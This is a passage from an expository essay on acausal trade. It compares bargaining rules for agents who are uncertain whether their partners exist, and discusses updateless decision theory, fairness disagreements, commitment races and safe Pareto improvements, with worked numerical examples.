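A later part of *Acausal trade* compares several rules the agents could follow. Agents 1 and 2 exist with probabilities q₁ and q₂, and both exist with probability q₁₂. As before, an agent's marginal cost equals the help it has already given.

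Armstrong first imagines disembodied souls, one for each utility function, negotiating before the universe begins. They could agree that whoever comes to exist will maximise u₁ + u₂. But then an agent with one chance in a billion of existing would count as much as one almost certain to exist, and would abruptly stop counting if its chance fell to zero. Armstrong therefore prefers q₁u₁ + q₂u₂, which weights each utility function by the probability that its agent exists.

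If agent 1 raises u₂ by x, this sum changes by q₂x − q₁x²/2, which is highest when x = q₂/q₁. Agent 1's threshold is therefore q₂/q₁, and by the same reasoning agent 2's is q₁/q₂. The thresholds multiply to 1, so the deal is efficient if both agents exist. When q₁ and q₂ are equal, both thresholds are 1, however small the probabilities, and the double decrease disappears.

The loss returns if an agent's utility counts only when that agent exists. Agent 1 knows that it exists, so it counts its own utility in full. It multiplies any benefit to agent 2 by q₁₂/q₁, the chance that agent 2 exists given that agent 1 does, and uses this fraction as its threshold.

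| What the agents maximise | Agent 1's threshold | Agent 2's threshold | Both thresholds if existence is independent and equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₁u₁ + q₂u₂, always counted | q₂/q₁ | q₁/q₂ | 1 |
| u₁ + u₂, each counted only if its owner exists | q₁₂/q₁ | q₁₂/q₂ | q |
| q₁u₁ + q₂u₂, each counted only if its owner exists | q₁₂q₂/q₁² | q₁₂q₁/q₂² | q |

Also applying the weights q₁ and q₂ favours the agent that is more likely to exist. If agents 1 and 2 exist with independent probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the unweighted rule has agent 1 give 0.5 and agent 2 give 0.9. With the weights, agent 1 gives 0.28 and agent 2 gives 1.62.

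A low probability of existing is not a problem in itself. If a single rare event creates both agents or neither, each agent that exists can be sure the other does too, and gives the full 1. If a coin toss decides which of them exists, neither gives anything. Treutlein finds the same in a model with many agents, where the gains from trade depend only on what agents believe after taking their own type into account.

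### What the early deal does for an agent that exists

Suppose again that each agent exists independently with probability q. Under the early deal, an agent that exists gives 1 no matter how much it doubts that others exist. As before, this leaves it worse off by (1 − q)²/2 than a threshold of q would, and it expects a net loss if q is below ½.

The souls may see this differently. If a soul that likes staples values them even in a world where nobody who likes staples ever exists, then help for a missing partner is not wasted. This is what each soul expects before anyone exists:

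| q | Always counted, threshold 1 | Always counted, threshold q | Counted only if the owner exists, threshold 1 | Counted only if the owner exists, threshold q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4500 | 0.4455 | 0.3600 | 0.3645 |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 0.1 | 0.0500 | 0.0095 | −0.0400 | 0.0005 |

Raising the threshold from q to 1 increases each soul's expected payoff by q(1 − q)²/2 if the utilities always count and reduces it by the same amount if they don't.

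The early deal therefore works only if agents' utilities count even in worlds where those agents don't exist, and if the agents that do exist keep a deal that no longer serves them best. Commitment alone isn't enough, because agents that care only about worlds where they exist would have committed to a threshold of q, which they would choose anyway.

Whether the first condition holds depends on what an agent values. Someone who wants only her own comfort has no stake in a world where she was never born, but someone who wants less suffering might care about suffering there too.

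Caring about such worlds can have strange results. The discussion of *In defense of open-minded UDT* includes an example of an agent with even odds of turning out to value puppies or rainbows. It can fill its world with either one. Rainbows are worth 100 if it values rainbows, and puppies are worth 90 if it values puppies. If each set of values counts only in the world where the agent holds it, the best policy is to make whichever the agent turns out to value, which scores 95 on average. If each set counts equally in both worlds, the best policy is to always make rainbows, which scores 100. The agent then makes rainbows even after learning that it values puppies, because rainbows are easier to produce.

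The early deal can also leave one side worse off in expectation when the probabilities are unequal. With independent probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, Armstrong's weighted sum has agent 1 give 0.56 and agent 2 give 1.8, which lowers agent 2's utility by 1.62. Even if utilities always count, the second soul's expected gain before anyone exists is 0.9 × 0.56 − 0.5 × 1.62, or about −0.31. It would have reason to refuse, as would any soul whose probability is below about 71% of the other's.

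The souls could instead use the Nash solution, which sets the thresholds at the cube roots of q₂/q₁ and q₁/q₂. Agent 1 would then give 0.82 and agent 2 would give 1.22. These thresholds also multiply to 1, and the souls would expect to gain 0.30 and 0.37.

### Agents that insist on a gain

Armstrong also considers agents that join only if they expect to gain after taking into account that they exist. He argues that this makes the double decrease worse, because some agents that would have maximised a mix of utilities against their own interests now stay out.

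Suppose q₁ is 0.9 and q₂ is 0.4, and the rule is to maximise u₁ + u₂, counting each utility only if its owner exists. Agent 2 would have to give 0.9, which lowers its own utility by 0.405, but it expects only 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 in return. It therefore refuses, and agent 1 misses an expected gain of 0.28. If the probabilities are independent, the agent less likely to exist refuses whenever its probability is less than half the other's.

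But the agents lose this trade because their rule is rigid, even though a deal could benefit both. If they used the Nash solution with no trade as the fallback, agent 1 would give 0.52 and agent 2 would give 0.69, and they would expect to gain 0.14 and 0.24 respectively. So agents can insist on a gain and still trade if they can adjust the terms.

### Would a rational agent keep the early deal?

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, gives agents a reason to keep it. An updateless agent chooses a policy, which assigns an action to every observation it might make. It picks the policy that looks best before it observes anything, then follows that policy. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, an updateless agent can always imitate an agent that reacts to everything it observes, but the reacting agent cannot imitate every policy.

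*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a card game. Alice draws a high or low card and may reveal it. Bob, who can predict her policy, then states a probability p that the card is high, and she loses p² dollars. If she holds a low card, revealing it saves her money. But if she always reveals low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 half the time, or $0.50 on average. If she never reveals her card, Bob always says ½ and she loses only $0.25.

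*Embedded Agency* treats this game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100. On heads it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, but an agent that has already seen tails loses $100 by paying and gains nothing. Similarly, an agent in the early deal has to give something up for an arrangement that looked good only before the agent knew of its own existence.

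Moral philosophers use a similar device. Ideal contractualism derives principles of justice from what rational people would choose together behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own positions from them. Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025) point out in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance* that this approach has profound difficulties with justice between generations.

Armstrong rejects the early deal in another part of *Acausal trade*. He argues that in Newcomb's problem, even an agent that follows causal decision theory can profit by changing its decision theory in advance. The same is true of counterfactual mugging if the agent thinks about it before the coin toss. But an agent that first hears of the problem after the coin has landed tails can no longer profit by becoming the kind of agent that pays.

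He adds a version in which the answer to 17 × 19 replaces the coin. An agent might briefly be unsure whether the answer is 323, but it should check the multiplication rather than commit itself on the basis of that doubt.

An agent can usually prepare for such problems early, but not before it exists. Armstrong writes that "never-existence insurance always arrives too late", because an agent already knows its utility function from its first moment and so gains nothing by agreeing to serve another one.

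He allows some exceptions. An agent might agree if it could be a simulation run to negotiate the deal before the real agent exists. A large network of agents could also make the deal profitable by enforcing it. An agent also has a reason to trade with the inhabitants of worlds where it never existed if those worlds are real and it cares about them, but that is ordinary acausal trade.

The last exception resembles evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe contains agents with most kinds of values, helping any of those values probably benefits someone. The problem of missing owners then mostly disappears, but agents still have to decide whether to honour the deal. In Treutlein's square-root example, agents that don't know their own type would agree to split resources equally. But an agent that has learned its type and is 75% confident that others share it would do better with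 no deal.

Yudkowsky defends updatelessness in the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. For an updateless agent, learning means responding to new information as its past self would have wanted. That response may not be best for the agent in the world where it finds itself, but an updateless agent doesn't take doing best in that world as the standard of rational choice.

Armstrong's argument therefore doesn't give such an agent a reason to abandon the deal. It does challenge the idea that other agents will become updateless out of self-interest. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* adds a challenge that applies even to agents that can modify themselves early.

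Alice and Bob each build a successor, and each successor can pay $1 to send the other's maker $10. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will build an updateless successor, which would make the same choice as hers if she also built an updateless one. Her updateless successor would therefore pay, expecting a gain of about $4. But Alice's choice of what to build gives her no evidence about what Bob will build or what his successor will do. From her point of view, paying wastes $1, so she builds a successor that never pays.

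This assumes that neither side can observe what the other has built. The reply in the discussion of *In defense of open-minded UDT* is that the argument fails if building a successor has the same correlations as the successor's later choice. Both sides of that exchange call this a big assumption.

Even agents that keep the early deal can't be sure their partners will keep it too. The early deal removes only the doubt about whether the partner exists. In the earlier example, where agent 1 also doubted that its partner would trade without contact or settle on the same deal, the threshold rises only from about 0.50 to 0.56.

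### Different priors and impossible partners

The souls are supposed to negotiate using a single set of probabilities. Armstrong asks where agents would get this shared prior. Suppose each agent thinks its own kind is 25% more likely to exist than the other's. Each then calculates a threshold of 0.8 using Armstrong's weighted sum. If both exist, their thresholds multiply to 0.64 and the deal is wasteful, although each gains only 0.02 less than it could have.

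Larger disagreements can do more damage. Martín Soto, who wrote *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues in reply to Yudkowsky that updateless agents with different priors may choose very different policies and fail to coordinate. They can't fix this by waiting for evidence to bring their beliefs together, because they have to decide beforehand how much to let evidence affect what they do. *Embedded Agency* notes a related limit on UDT, which makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation.

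An early deal also has to specify which possible agents it covers, and each improbable partner it includes makes it worse for the agents that exist. Suppose an agent in Armstrong's model can imagine 1,000 partners, each with a 1% chance of existing, and can help each one separately. With a threshold of 1 for each, it gives up 500 and expects 10 in return, whereas with a threshold of 0.01 it gives up 0.05 and expects 0.10.

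Some conceivable partners may be logically impossible, and Armstrong asks how much effort an agent should make to exclude them. One commenter on Soto's essay proposes that agents choose a policy using everything they can calculate but ignoring what they observe. This would exclude impossible partners and keep possible ones that happen not to exist. Soto replies that there is no sharp line between what an agent observes and what it calculates, and that other agents may not follow the same rule.

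### Learning more about the partner

Better information doesn't require an agent to keep a deal against its own interests. Suppose that both agents receive the same evidence and revise q in the same way. Each uses the new value of q as its threshold and expects half its square. If they start at q = 0.5 and the evidence is equally likely to raise or lower q, their average gains are:

| Evidence changes q to | Average expected gain | Share of the loss recovered |
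|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no evidence) | 0.125 | 0% |
| 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.130 | 4% |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.170 | 36% |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.205 | 64% |
| 1 or 0 | 0.250 | 100% |

In general, evidence raises the average gain by half the variance of the revised q, so weak evidence recovers very little of the loss. Even perfect evidence can't raise the average to the 0.5 that two partners certain of each other would gain, because half the time there is no partner.

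Evidence that reaches only one agent can help both. Suppose q is 0.5 and agent 1 will learn whether agent 2 exists, while agent 2 knows only that agent 1 will find out. If agent 2 doesn't exist, agent 1 gives nothing. If agent 2 exists, they use the Nash solution for one agent that is certain of its partner and one that is not, in which agent 1 gives 0.79 and agent 2 gives 0.63. Before agent 1 learns the answer, its expected gain is 0.157, up from 0.125. Agent 2's expected gain rises to 0.198, although it learns nothing about agent 1.

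Agent 1 would do even better if agent 2 didn't know about the evidence, because being known to be certain weakens agent 1's bargaining position. If agent 2 didn't know, both would give 0.5 when both existed, and agent 1 would still give nothing when it had no partner, so agent 1's expected gain would be 0.188.

When marginal cost is constant, evidence helps only if it could change an agent's decision. In a case from Finnveden, two players can each pay $1 to send the other $3. A cheap test will show whether one player's paying makes the other 50 or only 10 percentage points more likely to pay. If both results are equally likely, a player who always pays loses $0.10 on average, while one who pays only after the 50-point result gains $0.25 on average, before the cost of the test.

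When influence runs in one direction, it is less obvious what agents should try to learn. Finnveden describes a circle in which Alice's choice may influence Bob's, Bob's may influence Carol's, and Carol's may influence Alice's. Each link is equally likely to be complete or absent, and each player can pay $1 to send another $3. Alice does best to send money to Carol, since this is evidence that Bob will send money to Alice. Testing any one link costs $0.10.

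| Alice's policy | Average cost | Expected receipts | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay Carol | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Pay only if Alice influences Bob | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Pay only if Carol influences Alice | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

If Alice tests her own influence, Bob is likely to test his, and may then find no reason to pay. If she instead tests Carol's influence on her, Bob is likely to test Alice's influence on him, and he then withholds money only when Alice's choice would not have affected his. Finnveden finds this result puzzling, and it relies on the assumption that the players don't predict each other. When players have equal influence on each other, they want to know only whether it is strong enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

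Agents without contact can't run such direct tests. *Who's afraid of acausal trades* argues that an agent can know about a partner only what it can deduce from its model of the wider universe. To get better evidence, the agent must therefore improve its model of which agents are likely to exist and how they reason. A better model may change q somewhat, but will rarely bring it close to 0 or 1.

Some information prevents trades that would otherwise happen. In another of Finnveden's examples, Alice and Bob each have a 50% chance of gaining power, and they could agree that whoever gets it will help the other. If only one of them will get it, and the helper loses ½ while the other gains 1, each expects to gain ¼ from the agreement. Once Alice learns that she has the power, she can only lose by helping. But unlike the souls, Alice and Bob both exist before the outcome is settled, so they can commit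 to the agreement before they learn who has the power.

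## What is lost when agents disagree about what is fair?

Even two agents that know each other perfectly can fail to trade. On the curve u₂ = 10 − u₁²/10, suppose agent 1 considers the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution fair, which gives each agent 6.18. Agent 2 considers the Nash solution fair, which gives agent 1 5.77 and agent 2 6.67. Each helps only if it gets what it considers its fair share, and each correctly predicts that the other will do the same. So neither helps and both get nothing, although either could have conceded and lost only about 7% of the share it considered fair.

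A more accurate model of the other agent doesn't help, since it only confirms that the other agent won't compromise. People in the same position could argue or split the difference. Agent 1 could give way and take 5.77, but if its partners can predict this, they have a reason to adopt standards of fairness that leave it even less.

### Accepting an unfair deal some of the time

Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* proposes a compromise in which an agent may accept less than its fair share, but only if the other agent also gets less than the fair deal would have given it. The other agent then gains nothing by demanding more. The proposal takes each agent's standard of fairness as given.

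One way to apply this is to accept unfair offers at random. Suppose you think a fair deal would give both sides 10, and the other side offers a deal that gives it 15 and you 4. If you accept with probability p, it expects 15p, which is less than the 10 it would get from the fair deal when p is below 2/3. So you accept with a probability just under 2/3.

| | Other side expects | You expect | Total |
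|---|---|---|---|
| Fair deal | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Unfair deal, always accepted | 15 | 4 | 19 |
| Unfair deal, accepted just under 2/3 of the time | 10 | 2.67 | 12.67 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Your refusals lower the other side's average payoff by 5 and yours by 1.33, compared with always accepting. Compared with the deal you consider fair, you lose 7.33 on average and the other side loses almost nothing. The rule removes the other side's reason to exaggerate, but if it sincerely believes that 15 for itself and 4 for you is fair, it will make the offer anyway, and a third of the time neither side will get anything.

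Much less is lost when the disagreement is small. If the other side offers 11 for itself and 9 for you, you can accept up to 10/11 of the time, and at that rate your expected payoff is 8.18. But you need to know what the offer is worth to the other side. If the first offer is really worth 18 to it rather than 15, accepting two thirds of the time gives it 12, so it gains by making the unfair offer.

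Isolated agents receive no offers and cannot see the results of each other's coin tosses. But each can predict the other's demand and give less help. When marginal cost rises, this also wastes less than refusing at random.

In the two-room example, suppose agent 1 insists on the lopsided deal in which it gains 0.71 and agent 2 gains 0.28, while agent 2 thinks they should gain 0.5 each. If agent 2 refuses at random, accepting 71% of the time, agent 1 expects 0.5 and agent 2 expects 0.20. If agent 1 instead gives 0.47 and agent 2 gives 0.61, agent 1 still gains 0.5 and agent 2 gains 0.28. This is still wasteful, because their thresholds multiply to only 0.29 and their gains add up to 0.78, compared with 1 for the equal deal.

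### How much should an unfair demand cost?

In that last outcome, each agent gets what the other considers its fair share. Armstrong proposed this as a general rule in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post. On the curve, the rule gives 5.77 to agent 1 and 6.18 to agent 2, so each loses about 7% of what it thinks it deserves instead of all of it.

Yudkowsky would have the agents give up slightly more than Armstrong's rule requires. His example is a prisoner's dilemma played four times, in which constant cooperation gives each agent 12 and constant defection gives each 8. Agent 1 considers (12, 12) fair, and agent 2 considers (11, 13) fair. Under Armstrong's rule they would get (11, 12). Yudkowsky suggests something like (10, 11), which leaves each agent one unit below what the other thinks it deserves. To find such a deal, each agent can list deals, starting with the one it considers fair. Every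 later deal is worse for both agents and more unfair to the agent that made the list. The two lists should meet at a deal that is better than none, unless one agent has a very skewed idea of fairness.

The extra waste discourages inflated claims. Under Armstrong's rule, agent 2 gets 12 from agent 1 whether it claims 12, 13 or 20, so it has no reason to keep its claim modest. If a few other agents would give in to a claim of 13, agent 2 should make that claim to everyone. When two agents with inflated claims meet, they lose far more. Suppose instead that firm partners let agent 2 have only 11 when it claims 13. Claiming 13 then has a higher expected payoff than claiming 12 only if over half of agent 2's partners give in.

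Some commenters think the penalty should be close to zero, at least between agents that can read each other's code. An agent that reliably ignores blackmail gains nothing from extra punishment, and when two such agents honestly disagree, any penalty just makes both worse off. This seems right for two agents that know each other well. The case for a penalty is stronger when an agent has to choose one policy for many partners, some of whom may give in.

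### Outcomes that everyone considers fair

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turns Yudkowsky's idea into a general procedure. Each agent has a fair set, which is the set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. The agents find the outcomes that are in everyone's fair set and choose one that is Pareto efficient among those. The chosen outcome may not be Pareto efficient among all possible outcomes.

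The procedure needs at least one outcome that all the agents accept. Such an outcome is guaranteed to exist if each agent always has a response to the others' actions that keeps it from being exploited, and if its acceptable responses change continuously with those actions. A fixed-point theorem then shows that the agents' fair sets overlap.

For example, suppose two agents in a prisoner's dilemma cooperate with probabilities p and q, and their utilities are

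u₁ = 2q − p and u₂ = 2p − q.

Full cooperation gives each of them 1. But each agent thinks that it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit by which its own utility falls short of 1.1, it lowers the most it will let the other have by 0.1. Agent 1 therefore accepts an outcome only if

u₂ ≤ 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u₁),

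and agent 2 applies the same condition in reverse. The best outcome that meets both conditions has u₁ = u₂ = 23/30, or about 0.77, and each agent cooperates 77% of the time.

The agents lose 23% of what full cooperation would give them. Most of this loss comes from the disagreement itself, since they would get only 0.8 each even without a penalty. If the penalty rose from 0.1 to 0.5 per unit, they would get 0.5 each.

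An agent's fair set can also leave it open to exploitation. In another example, agent 2 considers any outcome fair if agent 2 cooperates, and agent 1 objects only if agent 2 gets more than agent 1. Every outcome in which agent 2 cooperates is acceptable to both, whatever agent 1 does. All of these outcomes are efficient among the acceptable ones, and the procedure picks one arbitrarily. Isolated agents would need a further rule to pick the same one. When there is only one efficient outcome, as in the previous example, they need to know only each other's fair sets.

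### Committing before looking

All of these methods assume that agents bring their standards of fairness to the trade and keep them. But an agent might do better by adopting a tougher standard before it finds out what the other will do. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs for Chicken:

| | Agent 2 dares | Agent 2 swerves |
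|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Agent 1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If agent 1 has irrevocably committed to daring, like the driver with no steering wheel, and agent 2 discovers this by modelling it, agent 2 swerves and agent 1 gets 5. Agent 1 would lose this advantage if it modelled agent 2 before committing and found that agent 2 had already committed to daring. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before modelling the other, but they crash if both do so.

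*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a race to make commitments, which agents may enter whenever they choose actions purely by expected consequences. Such agents make threats when threats are likely to work, and they give in to commitments they discover, however those commitments came about. The race depends on the order in which agents learn about each other, not on clock time. An agent in another universe can "move first" if its partner learns of that agent's commitment before making its own.

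In the race, each agent gains by committing earlier, while it still understands little, even though both would be better off if they thought longer and learned more about each other. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that, after only a little thought about game theory, commit to punishing bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet, these commitments lock them into a war. On the curve, they would be fighting over about 7% of what each agent expected.

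Correlation between the agents can discourage such commitments. In Chicken, suppose that whatever an agent does, the other makes the same choice with probability m. The expected payoff is then 5 − 14m for daring and 1 + 2m for swerving, so swerving is better if m is above 25%. As with threats, this gives agents in evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) a reason to avoid such commitments, but it gives no reason to agents that consider themselves unlike their partners.

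*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that agents in a *commitment race* need not rush (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). An agent can think for as long as it likes before it simulates anyone else. It should then commit to a demand that is likely to be compatible with the other agent's, and to a limited punishment in case the demands are incompatible.

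In the essay's example, two agents each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each also commits to destroying anything the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. They end up with 47% each, so they lose little when their demands overlap slightly. Larger overlaps destroy much more. Under the same rule, agents that each demanded 60% would end up with 20%, and agents that each demanded two thirds would end up with nothing.

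The essay's author later found a possible flaw. An agent could decide to yield to partners that committed without knowing it would yield, reasoning that this can't encourage partners that don't know about it. But if many agents make this exception, those that commit in ignorance do best, and the race to commit starts again. The author also came to doubt that an agent can plan its commitment without imagining its partner accurately enough to be influenced by that partner. One commenter thinks that refusing still works, because it punishes the earlier decision to become immovable.

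### Does updatelessness end the race?

Some people argue that an updateless agent never has to rush into a commitment, because it can later do what a wiser version of its past self would have committed to.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, accepts part of this argument. If an agent would have made a bad commitment only because it hadn't yet thought of another fair bargaining solution, updatelessness can prevent the mistake, provided that the agent can follow the ideal policy and others believe that it will. But the agent still has a reason to ignore what it learns about its partner's demand, because responding would weaken its position. If both agents ignore each other's demands, they are in effect playing Chicken without seeing the other's move. Each dares if it thinks the other is likely enough to swerve, and nothing guarantees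 that their priors match. With the payoffs above, an agent dares if it puts the chance that the other dares below 1/6, and if both agents do, they crash.

DiGiovanni raises a similar objection to the policy of making fair demands and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. The policy avoids conflict if almost everyone uses it, or if the other agent adjusts its demand. But an agent that uses it refuses to adjust its own demand, so it can't be confident that its partner will adjust. Even agents that share a decision theory may model the problem differently or start from different evidence.

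A commenter replies that an agent could read its partner's code, see that a high demand would fail, and make a moderate one instead. DiGiovanni answers that the same reasoning works in reverse, since an agent that has committed to a high demand can hope that its partner will read its code and back down. He still expects aggressive demands to be unusual, because more kinds of agents would accept fair ones. His argument shows that updateless agents can fail to agree, but not how often they will.

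### Making disagreement less costly

Agents that can't agree on a fair deal might still agree on a less destructive way to settle their conflict. Suppose two parties would go to war over some territory. They could instead hold a lottery in which each party's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. They don't have to agree on who deserves the territory, and both avoid the damage of fighting.

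Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed this idea in 2022 under the name safe Pareto improvement, meaning a change in how agents act that leaves none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have acted. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to Oesterheld's unpublished 2016 work on surrogate goals. A surrogate goal is an extra, less important aim that an agent adopts in the hope that others will threaten that aim instead of what the agent really cares about.

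Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate the idea by adding a third action, conceding, to agent 2's options in Chicken. If agent 2 concedes, agent 1 gets 8 and agent 2 gets 0. Agent 2 always does better by swerving, so normally it would never concede. But conceding produces a higher total payoff than any other outcome, and the agents can use it if they commit to sharing that payoff.

They do this through a token game, an idea from Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*. Each agent privately writes down "dare" or "swerve", and they reveal their choices together. They have already committed to what they will really do and pay after each result:

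| Choices written down | Payoffs in Chicken | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Agent 1 dares, agent 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Agent 1 swerves, agent 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if agent 1 writes "dare" and agent 2 writes "swerve", agent 2 actually concedes and agent 1 gives it 3 of the 8. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them actually crash with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise.

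The token game changes every payoff v in Chicken to 0.5v + 2.5, so it has the same strategic structure. An agent should still dare only if it thinks the chance that the other will dare is below 1/6. If the agents had changed only the crash payoff, raising it to −2, daring would be worthwhile up to a chance of 40%, and they might crash more often. Because the token game gives the agents no reason to act differently than in Chicken, they can expect to do better without agreeing on who would have swerved.

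*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) applies similar reasoning to someone who chooses which game a group will play but may be unable to predict which equilibrium the group would reach in any of the games.

### New kinds of commitment

Sauerberg and Oesterheld examine what agents can achieve if they can also destroy utility, pay each other or make contracts with outsiders. Destroying utility can help when the only way to improve agent 1's payoff would also raise agent 2's and so change the structure of the game. Agent 2 can preserve the structure by destroying its extra gain. But in two-player games where no improvement is possible without destroying utility, destroying it can benefit only one of the players.

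By selling a contract to an outsider, the agents can improve on ordinary Chicken without the option to concede. The contract pays its owner 24 if both agents choose to dare and nothing otherwise. If both choose to dare, they actually play an outcome with a total payoff of 6, then make payments that leave them with −9 each and the owner with 24. An outsider who thinks that each agent dares with probability 1/6 values the contract at 24/36, or two thirds of a unit. Selling it at that price raises the agents' expected total from 5⅓ to 6.

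In tests on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, token games with payments produced improvements much more often than earlier methods. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because they let the agents redistribute the gains, and agents who disagree about what is fair will favor different improvements.

Isolated agents can't use most of this. They can't reveal written choices at the same time or sign contracts. They can compensate each other only by giving help, and the giver may lose more or less than the receiver gains. An agent could destroy its own utility without its partner's help, but it would still need to coordinate with its partner on when to do so.

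### Programs that renegotiate

Programs that can read each other's code don't need to meet or sign a contract. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two assistants choosing a time for a meeting. The first slot gives them 3 and 1 respectively, the second gives them 1 and 3, and the third gives them 1 each. Both get 0 if they choose different slots, which can happen if each insists on its preferred slot, confident that the other will yield.

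A renegotiation program adds a second stage to whatever program its user would otherwise have submitted:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its default program.
2. If so, it works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that result, it carries out its part. Otherwise it does what its default would have done.

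If both assistants propose the third slot whenever their defaults clash, they each get 1 instead of 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players always have a renegotiation program they like at least as much as their default, as long as they are certain nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

The programs still have to propose the same improvement. To make this easier, each can name a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, the programs use a shared selection rule to choose an efficient outcome from the overlap. Suppose that on the curve, each agent accepts every outcome that gives neither of them more than its own fair deal would. The best outcome in the overlap is then (5.77, 6.18), the same as under Armstrong's rule.

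The main theorem guarantees only that each player gets at least the worst payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. This minimum is 1 for each assistant, and in Chicken each player gets at least 1 instead of the −9 from a crash. A player has no reason to refuse the minimum, because accepting it gives the other player no more than that player's own worst efficient payoff, or whatever it would have got anyway. A player willing to renegotiate up to that point therefore doesn't reward the other for bargaining harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players may fail to improve their outcome beyond it.

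The proof assumes that the programs can read each other exactly and recognise which ones renegotiate, and that the players know all the payoffs. It also assumes that each player is certain that offering the extra outcomes won't make the other withdraw any it would have accepted, and that players offer more when they are indifferent. DiGiovanni and colleagues don't require the players to predict each other's programs correctly, so the result is stronger than a claim about one equilibrium.

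### Do the guarantees help isolated traders?

In Armstrong's rooms, the theorem guarantees each agent no more than its ordinary fallback. Suppose every agent devoted its room entirely to agent 2's utility. The outcome would be efficient, since any change would leave agent 2 worse off (ignoring ties). But agent 1 would get no more than it gets without a deal, when agent 2 already devotes its room to itself. Agent 1's worst efficient payoff is therefore no higher than its fallback, and the same is true of agent 2. On the curve, the efficient deals run from (0, 10) to (10, 0), so the theorem guarantees each agent 0.

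The guarantee is worth more if disagreement leads to harm. In Treutlein's example of threats, the efficient outcomes in the payoff table are (4, 4), (2, 5) and (5, 2). If carrying out a threat would give the agents payoffs of (−3, 2), renegotiation raises agent 1's payoff to at least 2. This limits the damage from a commitment race, but two agents that merely refuse to help each other need a more generous form of renegotiation to recover any gains from trade.

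Renegotiation may also affect what agents demand. DiGiovanni makes this objection to Yudkowsky's lists of ever worse deals, but it applies to other ways of making conflict less harmful. If agent 2 knows that agent 1 has agreed to avoid the worst outcomes, agent 2 has less to lose from conflict and may demand more. Agent 1 might then prefer not to renegotiate. Agent 2 could promise to demand no more than it would have without the agreement, but agent 1 would have to verify what that demand would have been. Agent 1 might be able to do this with an accurate model of agent 2, but probably not with a rough one.

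The need for a shared selection rule is another obstacle. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that players have no reason to bargain over the rule, because each can adjust its set of acceptable outcomes to get the same result under any rule. In their argument, one player names a rule and the others report theirs in turn. Isolated agents can't do that, so they would have to find the same rule independently, as with a Schelling point. Agents in ECL also can't read each other's code to check who is willing to renegotiate. They would have to infer it from their own willingness, and an agent that insists on its own standard of fairness has some evidence that others will insist on theirs.

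## Does a deal hold among many agents?

A deal among more than two agents can fail even if they share a bargaining rule and a standard of fairness, because some of them may do better in a smaller group. The number of agents also affects how much they can gain.

### How gains grow with numbers

Suppose that n + 1 agents certainly exist in Armstrong's model, and that each one's marginal cost of helping another equals the help it has already given to that agent. Each agent gives 1 to each of its n partners at a total cost of n/2 and receives n in return, so it gains n/2. With two agents, each gains ½. With three, each gains 1, and with eleven, each gains 5. If an agent knows that one of its ten partners has dropped out, it loses a tenth of its gain, so there is no double decrease here.

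Gains fall further when an agent is unsure whether its partners exist. If each of n possible partners exists with probability q, the agent gives q to each and expects to gain nq²/2. With ten certain partners, it gains 5. With 100 possible partners that each have a 10% chance of existing, it still has ten partners on average but expects to gain only 0.5.

These figures assume that each new partner brings a new, easy opportunity to help. If helping instead gets harder as an agent's total help to everyone grows, the agent gives 1 and receives 1 in total, and gains ½, whether it has one partner or a hundred. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, makes a similar point about ECL, which it calls MSR. An agent that joins a larger compromise gets a smaller share of each partner's attention, and has to work out how to help three hundred sets of values instead of three.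 With unlimited computing power, it would be best to include everyone. Otherwise, the gains come from finding partners who are easy to help or who want similar things.

### One act that benefits several agents

The number of agents matters more when one act can serve several utility functions at once. Making Armstrong's green staples out of steel, for example, would also please an agent that likes magnetic things.

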